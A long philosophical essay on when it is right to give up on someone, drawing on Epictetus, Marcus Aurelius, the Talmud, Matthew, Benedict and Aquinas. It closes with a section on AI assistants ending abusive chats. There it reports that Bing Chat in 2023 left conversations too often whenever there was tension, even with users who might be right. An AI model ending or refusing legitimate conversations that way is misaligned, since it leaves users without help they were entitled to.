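The test for a hopeless opponent is easy to abuse. Epictetus calls the sceptic worse than a corpse without answering his argument, which is a serious one. In *Discourses* 1.27, he more modestly says that he has no leisure to debate sceptics. Even in a lawsuit over a bit of land, he says, he would call in someone else to speak for him. He thinks those with the time and ability should defend common sense, while a person with a troubled mind has more urgent work. Such a person can leave the argument without deciding that his opponent is hopeless.

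Epictetus doesn't extend this excuse to debaters who use tricks. In *Discourses* 1.7 (hosted by Perseids), a man offers to lead people to an impossible conclusion if they grant him a possible premise. Epictetus asks whether a sensible person should refuse to talk to him, and answers by asking who else is skilled enough to do so.

In *Discourses* 2.26, Epictetus blames the teacher for failures of persuasion. He says every rational soul dislikes contradiction and will give up a contradiction once it sees it. If a man persists in his error, the teacher has not shown him the contradiction, so Epictetus tells the teacher to "rather blame yourself than him who is not persuaded". This is hard to reconcile with 1.5, where some people see the contradiction and are unmoved.

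A teacher usually can't tell whether a man has seen the contradiction in his position. It is safer for the teacher to mistakenly blame himself than the man, because he will then try again. Epictetus's friend answered as stubbornly as someone beyond persuasion, yet further argument saved his life. Epictetus drew a gloomier lesson, saying he now understood the proverb that a fool can be neither persuaded nor broken.

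Epictetus thought people should respond like a stone to insults but not to reasoning. People can't always tell the two apart. He complained that if he told a man his desires were inflamed and his opinions rash, the man would leave saying Epictetus had insulted him, although nobody takes offence when a doctor tells them they have a fever. A student who had learned to ignore insults might also ignore this kind of criticism.

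### The visitor who got no answer

In *Discourses* 2.24, a man tells Epictetus that he has often come to hear him but has never had an answer, and begs him to say something. Epictetus replies that listening takes skill, just as speaking does, and asks what the man can follow and whether he knows what a proof or a contradiction is. He says the man has not made him want to speak, which a listener has to do, just as grass makes a sheep want to eat and a stone does not.

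The man says he is rich, handsome, strong, well born and an orator. Epictetus answers that Achilles and Agamemnon had such advantages too, and still quarrelled over a girl because they didn't know what was good for them. He ends by criticising the man's luxurious clothes and telling him to show himself worthy of hearing a philosopher.

The visitor was polite and had come back several times, which is stronger evidence that he was interested than his clothes are that he wasn't. Epictetus also compared philosophers to doctors, and a doctor who treats only promising patients will miss many of the people who need him most. Epictetus does eventually tell the visitor why he has been silent and what would change his mind, though he says he is doing even this unwillingly.

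### Company that changes the speaker

In *Discourses* 3.16 Epictetus warns his students to be careful about the company they keep. Someone who often talks and dines with others will either become like them or make them like himself, just as a dead coal beside a live one will either put it out or catch fire from it. Beginners can't bring people round to their way of thinking as Socrates could. Epictetus says that ordinary people will prevail over his students because they mean their bad opinions, while the students only recite their good ones. He tells the students to keep away until their opinions have set, because for now those opinions are like wax in the sun.

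A Stoic has a reason to avoid abusive people. Their insults can't harm him, but he may pick up their habits, and vice does harm. The decision depends on his weakness, so the same company may be dangerous for a student and safe for his teacher. The withdrawal is temporary, and he can make it without judging whether the other people can improve.

The *Handbook*, a short digest of Epictetus's teaching, says in chapter 33 what to do when a person can't leave. He should talk little and, above all, avoid gossip about other people. If he can, he should steer his companions towards a better subject, and if he is alone among strangers, he should keep quiet. When the talk turns obscene, he should rebuke the speaker if there is a good opportunity, and otherwise show his displeasure by falling silent, blushing and frowning.

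The frown keeps the listener's silence from looking like agreement. Epictetus doesn't allow this display of disapproval when the listener himself is insulted. In the same chapter, he says that people who hear that someone has been speaking ill of them should reply that the critic can't have known about their other faults.

### Teaching people or bearing with them

Marcus Aurelius, who was Roman emperor from 161 to 180 and had studied Epictetus, hardly considers giving up on anyone. In his private notes, the *Meditations*, he tells himself to teach a wrongdoer if he can (9.11). If he can't, he should remember that he was given kindness for this purpose, since even the gods are patient with such people. In 10.4 he tells himself to correct a man kindly and show him his mistake. If that fails, he should blame himself, or not even himself.

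Epictetus seems gentler elsewhere than he was with the visitor in luxurious clothes. In *Discourses* 2.22, he says a good man will be kind to people who are unlike him and ready to pardon them, because nobody gives up the truth willingly. He also says that a brother's bad behaviour is the brother's concern, while one's own task is to treat him properly. At dinner, he says, one does people good by giving way to them and bearing with them.

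The difference probably comes partly from their positions. A teacher has limited time and can choose his pupils. An emperor has to go on dealing with courtiers, generals and petitioners, and if he loses his temper he can have people killed. Marcus was also writing to restrain himself, and his advice to bear with people would mean something different if he had given it to the people who had to put up with him.

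Marcus does allow some distance. In 6.20 he describes a wrestling partner who scratches or head-butts people. They don't protest or suspect him of plotting against them, but they watch out for him and keep out of his way, without hatred. Marcus wants to behave like this in the rest of life. Similarly, in 8.50 he says one can throw away a bitter cucumber and walk around brambles on a path without needing to ask why the world contains such things.

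A Stoic who keeps his distance in this way doesn't change how he feels about the other man. He doesn't have to show that the man is hopeless or has injured him, and he can wrestle with him again tomorrow. But the man may never find out why people avoid him. By the advice in 10.4, someone should have told him about his nails before avoiding him.

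## Rabbinic and Christian limits on rebuke

Leviticus 19:17 forbids Israelites to hate a brother in their hearts and commands them to rebuke their neighbour. Marcus Aurelius advised avoiding a wrestling partner who scratches, but without hating him. Someone who follows this advice and never tells the man about the scratching has obeyed only half of the verse. Rabbinic and Christian writers started from this duty to speak, so they had to work out its limits.

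### Struck, cursed or reprimanded

The main rabbinic discussion is on page 16b of Arakhin, a tractate of the Babylonian Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and debate compiled by about the sixth century. In the translation in Hadran's *Arakhin 16*, the rabbis notice that the biblical command to rebuke a neighbour doubles the Hebrew verb for rebuke, and conclude that someone whose rebuke fails must try again. But he must not shame the neighbour so much that the neighbour's face changes, because the same verse warns against bearing sin on the neighbour's account.

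The rabbis of the Talmud then ask how long a person must keep rebuking an offender. Rav says until the offender hits him, Shmuel says until the offender curses him, and Rabbi Yohanan says until the offender reprimands him. A later rabbi derives all three answers from one biblical quarrel. When Jonathan defended David to his father, King Saul, Saul grew angry, insulted Jonathan and his mother, and finally threw a spear at him. Each answer ends the duty at a different point in this quarrel. If the duty ends at the reprimand, Jonathan continued longer than he had to. The Talmud explains that he loved David so much that he put up with more than the law required.

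The duty to rebuke does not end after a set number of attempts. Dafyomi.co.il's *Until When Must One Rebuke?* summarises a passage in another tractate in which someone suggests that the doubled verb means two rebukes, and a rabbi called Rava replies that it means even a hundred. A Confucian minister could leave after three remonstrances however the ruler had received them, but here the limit depends on how the offender reacts. Oddly, this rule would require Craftsman Qing to keep talking about the temple for life, because Duke Zhuang of Lu was always civil and never listened, while the duty to rebuke a man who lashes out at the first criticism would soon end.

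Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, says to rebuke an offender privately and gently, then a second and a third time, and to continue until he assaults the speaker and says "I refuse to listen." Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Mitzva of Rebuking a Sinner* points out that Maimonides requires both the assault and the declaration. The rule makes more sense if the abuse is evidence that the offender will never listen, because an assault alone might only be temper and the declaration leaves much less doubt.

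According to the passage in Sefaria's *Remembrance and Forgiveness*, Maimonides also lets the victim of a wrong say nothing to an offender who is very coarse or has a disturbed mind, provided the victim forgives him inwardly. Maimonides calls this pious, because the Torah forbids only the hatred. This exemption can't apply to a bystander, who has nothing of his own to forgive.

Arakhin next discusses guests, who should not change lodgings lightly because people will think badly of both guest and host. Rav and Shmuel agree that a guest may leave if the host hits him or puts the guest's packed clothes on his back. They disagree about a host who hits his wife, though neither considers what would happen to her after the guest, the only witness, had left. Rav thinks the guest should stay, since nobody is hurting him, and Shmuel thinks he may leave, since he will end up fighting with the host.

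### Words that will not be heard

Another tractate seems to contradict all this. In Sefaria's translation of Yevamot 65b, Rabbi Ile'a teaches that just as it is a mitzva (a commandment or good deed) to say what people will heed, it is a mitzva not to say what they won't. Rabbi Abba goes further and says silence is obligatory, quoting Proverbs 9:8, "Do not reprove a scorner lest he hate you". Other traditions mostly permit people to stop when rebuke is futile, but Rabbi Abba considers it wrong to continue.

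A third tractate, Shabbat, supports the stricter view of the duty to speak. In Sefaria's translation, Rabbi Zeira urges Rabbi Simon to rebuke the household of the exilarch, the political head of Babylonian Jewry. Rabbi Simon says they won't accept it from him, and Rabbi Zeira tells him to do it anyway. In a scene in heaven, God wants to spare the righteous, but Justice objects that they never protested against the wicked. God says He knows that the wicked would not have listened. Justice asks whether the righteous knew that, and God gives way. People who predict that nobody will listen are claiming knowledge that, in this story, only God has.

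Medieval authorities reconciled these passages in two main ways, which Kwass (2016), in *The Mitzva of Rebuke*, traces to different ideas of what rebuke is for. In the *Sefer ha-Chinukh*, a guide to the commandments, rebuke is meant to improve the offender. If he certainly won't listen, speaking embarrasses the speaker and helps nobody, so the duty to continue until he strikes the speaker applies only while there is some chance he will listen. In the *Sefer Yere'im*, rebuke is also a protest. A person who sees a deliberate sin must react even if the sinner won't listen, and may keep quiet only about sins committed unknowingly, because a warning the sinner ignored would make the sin deliberate.

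The sixteenth-century authority Moses Isserles ruled that someone who knows a group will ignore him should rebuke it once, but should keep rebuking an individual until that person hits or curses him. Zimmerman's *Tokhacha II* reports Aharon Lichtenstein's explanation that the single rebuke is owed to God, as a refusal to stay silent about sin, while further rebukes are for the sinners' benefit and are pointless if they won't listen. This explains the rule about groups well, but not why anyone should keep rebuking an individual who won't listen either, unless an individual is harder to give up on than a group.

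Later authorities narrowed the duty. Kwass reports that Akiva Eiger did not require rebuke when it would clearly get no positive response, and that the *Bi'ur Halakha* excused people from rebuking those who had rejected the commandments altogether, because such people no longer counted as the "neighbour" of the verse. Elchanan Wasserman replied that they were still Jews for whom others were responsible, so anyone who could influence them still had to try.

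Confucius told Zigong to stop advising a friend who wouldn't listen, but he left open what to do if the friend is cheating somebody. In that case, Yahadut's *Protest* requires an objection even when the friend is sure to ignore it, because it may influence him later or influence others who hear of it. One objection is enough, which is much easier to ask of a bystander than a hundred, and the person being cheated at least learns that somebody noticed.

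### The Gospel procedures

In Matthew 18:15–17, Jesus tells his followers what to do when a brother sins against them:

1. Tell him his fault in private. If he listens, "you have gained your brother".
2. If he doesn't, take one or two others along as witnesses.
3. If he won't listen to them, tell the church.
4. If he won't listen even to the church, let him be "as a Gentile and a tax collector".

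Each step involves more people and further damages the offender's reputation. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, collected earlier explanations of the order in his *Summa Theologiae*. In New Advent's *Question 33. Fraternal correction*, he quotes Augustine's reason for starting in private, that a man shamed in public may begin to defend his sin. He also gives three reasons for bringing witnesses, who can confirm that the act was a sin, establish that it happened if the offender repeats it, or prove that the person rebuking him "has done what he could". In the last two roles, witnesses also protect the offender from an accuser who has exaggerated his fault or given up too soon.

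The last step is hard to interpret. Observant Jews of the time generally kept their distance from Gentiles and tax collectors, so the natural meaning is that the community should no longer treat the man as a member. But in the same Gospel Jesus eats with tax collectors and calls one to be a disciple. The instructions also come between the parable of a shepherd who goes looking for one lost sheep and a saying about forgiving a brother seventy-seven times (or seventy times seven). Read as a whole, the chapter gives the community reason to look for the man even after it stops counting him as a brother.

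Two other sayings allow a speaker to withdraw sooner. In Matthew 7:6, Jesus tells his listeners not to give what is holy to dogs or throw pearls before pigs, which may trample the pearls and then turn and attack. A speaker who does so wastes something valuable and puts himself in danger. Jesus gives no test for recognising people who would react this way, so a proud speaker will apply the saying too widely. But it follows a warning to remove the beam from one's own eye before removing the speck from a brother's. Rabbi Tarfon used almost the same image in Arakhin when he doubted that anyone in his generation could accept rebuke, because a man told to remove a splinter from between his eyes would tell his critic to remove a beam from between his own.

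In Matthew 10:14, Jesus tells the disciples he is sending out to preach to shake the dust off their feet as they leave any house or town that won't receive them or listen. One refusal is enough reason to leave. The disciples have many towns to visit and no earlier tie to the people who reject them, whereas the man in Matthew 18 is a brother. By shaking off the dust, the disciples also show the townspeople that they are leaving on purpose, just as Confucius sang to let Ru Bei know that he had turned him away on purpose.

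### Benedict's steps

Benedict of Nursia, who wrote a rule for monks in sixth-century Italy, turned the instructions in Matthew 18 into a disciplinary procedure for people who had to go on living together. It applies to monks who are obstinate, disobedient, proud, given to grumbling or contemptuous of their seniors. Erie Benedictines' *excommunication for faults* (2025), a modern commentary, notes that Benedict does not punish incompetence, ignorance or weakness. Chapters 23 to 28, in the translation that Project Gutenberg hosts, set out these steps:

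1. The seniors warn the monk in private, twice.
2. If he doesn't change, he receives a public rebuke before the whole community.
3. If that fails, the abbot excludes him, provided he understands how serious the penalty is. Otherwise he receives corporal punishment.
4. If exclusion fails, the abbot has him beaten.
5. If he still doesn't change, or proudly defends what he did, the abbot and all the monks pray for him.
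6. If even prayer fails, the abbot expels him.

Exclusion has two degrees. For a lighter fault, the monk eats alone, about three hours after everyone else, and may not lead a psalm or read a lesson in the oratory. For a graver fault, he may not join the others at table or in the oratory. He works alone, and no monk may keep him company or talk to him without the abbot's order. Anyone who does incurs the same penalty.

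Benedict's exclusion of a monk looks a lot like the Buddhist suspension of contact, but it adds a duty of care. Chapter 27 of his Rule tells the abbot to act like a doctor and send *senpectae*, mature and wise monks who console the excluded man as if in secret and encourage him to make amends, "lest too much sadness swallow him up" (translation in PALNI's *The Abbot’s Care for the Excommunicated*). The rest of the community openly withdraws, so he can still feel the loss of company that is supposed to change his mind, but the *senpectae* keep talking to him and can notice if the loss overwhelms him.

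The procedure is much weaker at finding out whether the monk is guilty. These chapters give him no appeal, and Benedict considers a monk proud if he defends his conduct after repeated correction. An innocent monk who protests therefore looks like a hardened offender. Grumbling is also an offence, although a monk may have good reason to complain. The beatings have no merit, even if they were ordinary discipline at the time.

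Benedict explains nearly every step before expulsion as treatment for the monk's own good, but he justifies expulsion as a "knife of amputation" that stops one diseased sheep from infecting the flock. Under chapter 29, a monk who leaves through his own fault and wants to return must promise full reparation and take the lowest place. If he leaves again, the community takes him back, up to a third time, and after that he can never return. Benedict doesn't say whether this applies to a monk the abbot has expelled. The limit is on readmissions, so a monk who comes back and stays can be corrected any number of times without using up his chances.

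### Aquinas on correction that does harm

*Fraternal correction* is the Christian duty to admonish a wrongdoer for that person's own good. Aquinas regards it as an act of charity that anyone may perform, even towards a superior. Correction that protects other people and the common good is, for him, an act of justice. It may involve punishment, and he reserves it for church superiors (prelates).

In article 6, Aquinas argues that people should give up fraternal correction if the offender will probably ignore the warning and become worse, because its only purpose is to improve him. He thinks official correction should go ahead anyway, just as a judge sentences a criminal even if it will upset him. Punishment may force an unwilling offender to stop, and if he is incorrigible, it still deters others.

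Aquinas relies on the same proverb about the scorner as Rabbi Abba. He quotes a gloss, or marginal comment, that one should not fear the scorner's insults but should fear making him worse by earning his hatred. Being insulted is therefore not a reason to stop rebuking him. Futility alone is not a sufficient reason either, because in article 8 Aquinas says that once private warnings are clearly useless, the next step is to call witnesses, unless that too would probably make the offender worse.

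He also saw how easily people could abuse the exception. Silence deserves credit when it comes from charity, as when a man waits for a better moment or fears doing harm. But a man commits a mortal sin if he thinks he could probably turn someone from sin and says nothing because he cares more about his own safety or money. An adviser who calls a case hopeless because he is afraid is therefore gravely at fault, though only he can tell whether fear or charity keeps him silent.

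Moshe Feinstein, a twentieth-century authority on Jewish law, considered whether a rabbi should ask his congregation not to talk until the end of the shofar (ram's horn) blowing at the Jewish New Year, even if most of them would ignore him. Torah In Motion's *Erachin 16* reports his observation that urging people to follow the law is part of a rabbi's job. A friend, who does not have that job, could reasonably keep quiet.

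The distinction works less well as a division between officials and everybody else. Aquinas says that anyone who learns of a secret plot to betray the country must denounce it at once, unless he is firmly convinced that a private warning would prevent the harm. He also lets a subject rebuke a prelate in public when the faith is in danger. These people hold no office, but they are protecting others, so their duty doesn't lapse just because the wrongdoer will take the correction badly. Whether it lapses depends on the purpose of the correction, and office determines only who may punish.

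The exemption for officials is also too broad. If means must suit their ends, an official should hold back when punishment would damage the common good, for instance by splitting a community or driving an offender to do worse to other people. Solomon ibn Adret, a rabbi in thirteenth-century Spain, cited the example of King David, who overlooked the misconduct of Joab and Shimei although both deserved death. In a responsum that Zimmerman quotes, ibn Adret concluded that ignoring a sin is "occasionally a positive commandment" and that force can produce the opposite of its intended effect. Aquinas could accept this without giving up his main point, since David was considering the needs of the kingdom rather than the offenders' feelings.

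## Where the traditions disagree

Writers in all these traditions think patience has limits, but they give different reasons for those limits and disagree about who should continue past them.

| Tradition | Ground for withdrawal | Attempts required | Who may not withdraw | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian, at court | The ruler ignores advice, or serving him means complicity | Three in the *Book of Rites*; none once killing starts | Sons; for Zhu Xi, the ruler's relatives | The ruler sends for the minister |
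| Confucian, elsewhere | Speech is futile, or a pupil makes no effort | No number, but self-examination comes first | Sons | The pupil tries harder, or the quarrelsome man calms down |
| Buddhist | Disrespect for the teaching, harm to the community, or refusal of all correction | Every method of teaching, before the gravest silence | A preceptor whose pupil behaves well | An apology or a formal request |
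| Stoic | A post allows no useful work, or company corrupts | No number | For Helvidius, a serving senator | A student returns once his opinions have set |
| Rabbinic | The offender turns abusive, or certainly won't listen | "Even a hundred" | For Wasserman, anyone with influence over the offender | Not needed, since only the rebuke stops |
| Christian | The offender ignores the church, would get worse, or endangers others | Three stages in Matthew | Prelates, and anyone protecting others | Repentance; Benedict takes a monk back up to three times |

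### Whether an insult is enough

Very few of the grounds for withdrawing concern the speaker's own dignity. The Buddha kept talking to the brahmin who cursed him, and Epictetus wanted his students to react to insults no more than a stone would. The closest exceptions are the Buddhist rule that lets a community refuse gifts from someone who reviles monks, and Shmuel's ruling that the duty to rebuke ends when the offender curses.

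Most of these positions are compatible if an insult justifies withdrawal only when it attacks what the insulted person is teaching or serving. A pupil who calls his teacher a fool in private insults only the teacher. If he does it every morning in front of the class, the other pupils may stop learning, and the teacher can send him out for their sake.

The remaining case is contempt that harms nobody else and interrupts nothing. Strawson's lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), gives a reason to count even this as an injury. If someone steps on another person's hand while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the victim will resent the contempt far more. The injury in deliberate rudeness or insult lies mainly or entirely in the attitude it displays. A Stoic could agree that people mind contempt and still deny that they should. Strawson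 thinks that minding it is part of any ordinary relationship, and that the frame of mind that excludes resentment also excludes gratitude and forgiveness.

If an insult does no harm, as the Stoics argue, the person insulted has one less reason to leave but no new reason to stay. The Buddha had a reason to stay because he was a teacher and the brahmin could learn, but a dinner guest usually has none. So the disagreement matters mainly for people who owe the other person something. For them, a single insult is weak evidence of contempt, because the other person may not have realised what he was saying or may have been under great strain.

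A Stoic counts vice as a real harm, so he would have to reconsider if people who put up with abuse for years tended to become servile or cruel. Someone who thinks an insult is enough reason to withdraw should reconsider if people who stay calm and continue the conversation usually get an apology and come to no harm.

### How to know that speech is futile

A rule of three attempts is easy to follow, but three refusals are weaker evidence than they seem that a ruler cannot be persuaded. Suppose that half of all rulers are open to persuasion, and that any one speech wins over such a ruler one time in three. After three failures, a minister should still put the chance that his ruler is open to persuasion at about 23%, and the chance that a fourth speech will work at nearly 8%. After ten failures, the chance that the ruler is open to persuasion is under 2%, and the chance that the next speech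 will work is about 0.6%.

The starting numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed limit can't suit every case. An 8% chance is well worth another speech when lives depend on it, but probably not when little is at stake. The calculation also treats each speech as a fresh attempt, so a minister who only repeats himself learns less than the calculation suggests.

Case-by-case judgement can take all this into account, but a speaker who gives up too soon rarely finds out, because he never makes the speech that would have worked. One who persists too long sees each new attempt fail. Someone who learns only from his own experience will therefore tend to give up earlier and earlier. Requiring a minimum number of attempts corrects for this, and works best when the speaker uses his judgement after reaching it.

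Some people seem hopeless from the start, such as those who, in Mencius's phrase, do violence to themselves by attacking morality whenever they talk. *Giving Up on Someone* (Bhardwaj, 2023) discusses a modern version of this view by the philosopher Elinor Mason. Mason holds that ordinary blame is a message, and has no point when the other person's values are too different for him to take it in. The blamer can still turn to "detached blame", which lets her express disapproval to her peers and manoeuvre around the offender.

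Bhardwaj answers by citing C. Thi Nguyen's work on echo chambers, whose members learn to distrust every outside source. Arguing with a neo-Nazi may be useless because he discounts the speaker in advance. But someone who slowly earns his trust may get him to re-examine his beliefs. This is hard and tiring, but people have left such movements this way. If this is right, staying in contact can be worthwhile even when arguing is futile, and a speaker who has run out of arguments has a reason to change the subject before he has a reason to leave.

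A conversation may also be hopeless because the speaker is bad at persuading people. Bhardwaj replies that such speakers should learn to do it better, not consider themselves excused from trying. That is reasonable advice for a parent or a teacher, who will need the skill for years. It makes more sense for a bystander who will have only one conversation to fetch somebody else, which Matthew's procedure allows by providing for witnesses.

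People who favour withdrawing after a fixed number of refusals should abandon that rule if records of real disputes show that many people were persuaded on the fifth or tenth attempt. But if speakers' predictions about who would listen were no more accurate than a count of refusals, people who prefer to rely on judgement should accept a fixed number.

### For whose sake one leaves

A minister may leave to preserve his own integrity, to shock the ruler into changing, or to protect the ruler's subjects, and he would leave differently in each case. If he cares only about his own integrity, he can leave in secret. If he wants to change the ruler, he has to leave in a way the ruler can understand and reverse. To protect the subjects, he may have to tell them what he knows.

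In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman studied a similar choice among dissatisfied customers and members of organisations, who can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). When leaving is easy, complaint tends to weaken, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. For example, when parents who would have fought to improve a bad state school move their children to a private one, the state school loses its best critics.

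A complaint carries more weight when the threat to leave is credible and the person making it would rather stay. Loyalty therefore matters, because it keeps people arguing longer before they leave. A critic who will obviously never leave is easy to ignore. During the Vietnam War, some White House officials who opposed the war but didn't resign became official dissenters, whose objections their colleagues could predict and discount.

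By this standard, Mencius left Qi well. The king could see that he was really going, and the three nights he took to pass Zhou suggested that he would have liked to stay. The rule of three remonstrances can work similarly, because a ruler who knows the rule knows that his minister will leave after a third refusal. But a ruler who wants the minister to leave can simply refuse three times.

Hirschman thought officials should be readier to resign under protest and keep criticising from outside, because they still have to live with a government's policies after they leave it. The officer in the Chinese Text Project's *Qu Li II* does nearly the opposite. He crosses the border visibly in mourning, in shoes of untanned leather and with his horses' manes undressed, but he doesn't claim to have been in the right. His silence spares the ruler, while a public protest does more for the people the policy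 will harm, if it comes early enough for them to act on it.

A person can also keep their integrity by staying and objecting. Hirschman originally thought that complaining took time, effort and perhaps money, while leaving generally took none of these except where there was loyalty. He later decided that he had underrated complaint, partly because speaking up can be a benefit to the speaker rather than a burden. The *Sefer Yere'im* likewise values a protest that nobody heeds. An adviser who objects openly can therefore keep a clear conscience without resigning, unless his daily work itself does the harm.

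People who withdraw to avoid complicity often forget that someone else will have to deal with the person next. Bhardwaj's example is white Americans who proudly cut off friends and relatives for posting racist remarks. They leave the people the remarks were about to challenge them, though those people were hurt more and are in a worse position to do it. Small withdrawals can also add up. If everyone in an office independently avoids a boring colleague, he ends up with nobody to talk to, so Bhardwaj thinks people should check whether he has other friends before they drop him.

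This consideration is strongest when the person who stays has some influence and faces little risk. Bhardwaj excuses people who face a special danger, such as those traumatised by past violence, and suggests that the others share the work so that nobody has to face the offender alone. Nobody may enforce this duty, but it is still demanding for a person whose racist cousin has never changed his mind.

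A person who wants to leave to keep his integrity has reason to stay if the wrong will get worse without him, or if someone weaker will have to take his place. Someone who stays to protect others should be able to name a harm he has prevented. If he can't after several years, he has little left to justify his complicity.

### Whether giving up on someone wrongs them

Someone can leave without harming anyone and still seem to have treated the person he left unjustly. Strawson described what that injustice might be. In ordinary relationships, people thank, resent and forgive one another, and so treat one another as answerable for what they do. With a young child or a severely deranged person, they tend to take what he calls the *objective attitude*, seeing someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps simply avoid. This attitude leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love. Someone who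 takes it wholeheartedly can still fight or negotiate with the other person, but he can only pretend to reason or quarrel with him.

People can also take this attitude to normal adults, as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". Strawson thought they couldn't keep it up for long. If the strain continued, they would have to do something else, such as break off the relationship.

Someone who stays can give up on a person more completely than someone who leaves. A courtier who stops arguing with his king and instead flatters him into doing less damage has given up on him, even though he still comes to court every day. A minister who objects, fails and resigns has treated the king throughout as a man who could have chosen better.

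Strawson was describing how people respond to one another, and did not argue that the objective attitude wrongs anyone. Bhardwaj does argue this, after separating giving up on a relationship from giving up on a person. Someone who gives up on a relationship may see less of the other person, or nothing at all, but would still respond to news that he had changed. Someone who gives up on the person closes off every future dealing that would leave them vulnerable to him, as far as they can. This may take either of two forms:

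- *Permanent objectivity.* A woman who has to go on working with a man who behaved appallingly might study him as an anthropologist would, expecting the worst and never getting angry. Bhardwaj disagrees with Strawson that this can't last, and considers it impermissible on broadly Kantian grounds, because people owe it to one another to regard one another as capable of choice.
- *Closing the door in anger.* She might instead refuse all contact and all reconciliation but still hold him responsible. Bhardwaj permits this after due care, which includes checking that the response is proportionate. Cutting off a sibling for one unkind remark usually fails that check. So does staying with a violent partner who asks for yet another chance.

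The prohibition on permanent objectivity is hard on victims of abuse, who may need detachment to recover their self-respect. Bhardwaj argues that, for a Kantian, their situation excuses the detachment without making it right, and it would be better if they could eventually see the wrongdoer as responsible again. Non-Kantians may conclude that the victim does nothing wrong, which seems the better answer, at least where the abuser lost any claim to the victim's attention by misusing it. Bhardwaj accepts temporary detachment for a limited purpose, such as nursing an ageing parent whose opinions are vile.

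It is less clear that managing a person wrongs him if he never finds out. A Kantian will say that it does, whatever the results. Anyone else has to identify what he has lost, and Bhardwaj suggests that he loses criticism. People who have stopped blaming him may also stop telling him what he did, when hearing it might have led him to change. This suggestion can be investigated. If people who are only managed turn out to be at least as likely to reform as people who are confronted, only the Kantian argument remains.

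Taking the objective attitude toward people can also settle whether they count as members of the moral community. Bagnoli (2021) argues in *The objective stance and the boundary problem* that this attitude suspends the expectations we have of people we relate to as equals, and that people negotiate the limits of the moral community partly by taking it. Mencius places an incorrigible man outside those limits when he compares him to a brute, and the *Bi'ur Halakha* does the same to those who reject the commandments when it rules that they are no longer the "neighbour" whom one must rebuke. Bagnoli would rather use resentment and the other ordinary reactions to keep the community open to more people.

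Most of the withdrawals in the table mean giving up only on a relationship, because the person left behind can do something to restore it. In the clearest example, a Buddhist preceptor has to accept his pupil's apology. The silence that the Buddha compared to killing comes closer to giving up on the person.

### Roles that forbid leaving

Two reasons could explain why some roles, such as a son's, forbid leaving. One is that nobody else can do the job. Zisi had this kind of reason for staying in Wei during the raid, and a competent replacement would presumably have released him. The other is that the relationship itself forbids leaving, as Zhu Xi thought it did for a ruler's relatives, so a replacement would make no difference.

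A simple case shows whether someone thinks a man must stay with his abusive father because the father needs care or because they are family. Suppose the man's brother is willing to look after the father and would do it well. Someone who would now let the man leave was relying on the father's need for care, while someone who would still require him to stay was relying on the family tie and should explain to him what his presence achieves.

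Bhardwaj bases the duties of parents and teachers mostly on what the other person needs. Children and pupils rely on them for help in becoming better people, so parents and teachers should give them extra benefit of the doubt, especially when the adults hold power in the relationship. They may also have to recognise when they are the wrong person to help and find someone better suited, which is roughly why Mencius wanted fathers to let other men teach their sons. Bhardwaj holds that even family ties are conditional, and that it would be deeply harmful to insist that a child whose parents abused him must care for them in old age. He should weigh the decision with special care because of the tie, but people who leave a parent have almost always done so already, because leaving is so painful.

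Forbidding exit also affects how people complain. Hirschman counted the family among the groups in which people can speak up but can hardly leave. A son who has to stay has a strong reason to speak, since he will live with the consequences. But he can't threaten to leave, and a father who knows this can safely ignore him. The tears in the *Book of Rites* may be all that is left to a son who has used up his arguments and can't make that threat.

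If anyone may leave any role, the other person can no longer rely on an unconditional promise to stay. A small child who thinks his mother may leave if he behaves badly enough will probably hide his worst behaviour from the person best able to help with it. This is a strong argument for binding parents to young children, but a much weaker one for binding adult children to their parents, because the parents once had the power and the choice. Defenders of the stricter rule for sons would need to show that a father treats his son better when he can never lose him. The case of Kuang Zhang, whose father drove him away for urging him to be good, does not support that claim.

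## What AI assistants do when users abuse them

An AI assistant's developer decides whether it can leave a conversation and what has to happen first. A few developers have described their rules, and researchers have measured how models behave under abuse. The results differ widely between companies, and sometimes between models from the same company.

### Early exits

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations in two ways, according to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025). An automated classifier could end a chat, and the model had instructions to stop responding when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension" with a user. Users complained that Bing left too often, probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. Tension is a poor test for abuse, since a user who keeps insisting that the chatbot has a fact wrong will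 cause tension and may be right.

Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Anthropic's Claude, lets the model block a user permanently or for a period the model chooses. Permanent blocks mostly follow abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service.

### Claude's tool for ending conversations

Anthropic's own tool, introduced in 2025, is much narrower. The company presented it as a precaution in case its models have a welfare to protect. Ensign and colleagues list the conditions it gave to Claude Opus 4:

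- Claude may use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user.
- It must give an explicit warning first.
- It must never use the tool where there may be self-harm, suicide, a mental health crisis or violence.
- If the user asks Claude to end the conversation, the user must confirm that they understand this is permanent.

The ending is permanent only for that conversation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, the user can start a new chat without apologising or waiting. Claude's relationship with the user stays as it was, so ending a conversation is a much milder step than Auren's block.

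The exception for people at risk applies however abusive the user is. A person in crisis may be insulting because of the crisis, and ending the conversation could hurt them. But Claude has to recognise the danger from text alone, so the exception helps only people whose messages show that danger.

Anthropic said in 2025 that "the vast majority of users" would never see Claude end a conversation. Goa reports that the company published no figures on how often this happens, either then or with its new policy. The statement is compatible with very different rates, since it would be true even if a company with 100 million users cut off a million of them.

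Anthropic does publish the number of accounts it bans, which was 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That number covers every kind of violation and predates the rule against cruelty to models, so it can't replace the missing figure.

### The rule against cruelty to models

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new rules that took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This clause ends a list that mostly protects people, for example from bullying and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It applies to developers and businesses that build on Claude as well as to people who chat with it.

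The clause has no exemptions, but Anthropic described some when it announced the change. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes the company as saying the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It does not apply to common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research.

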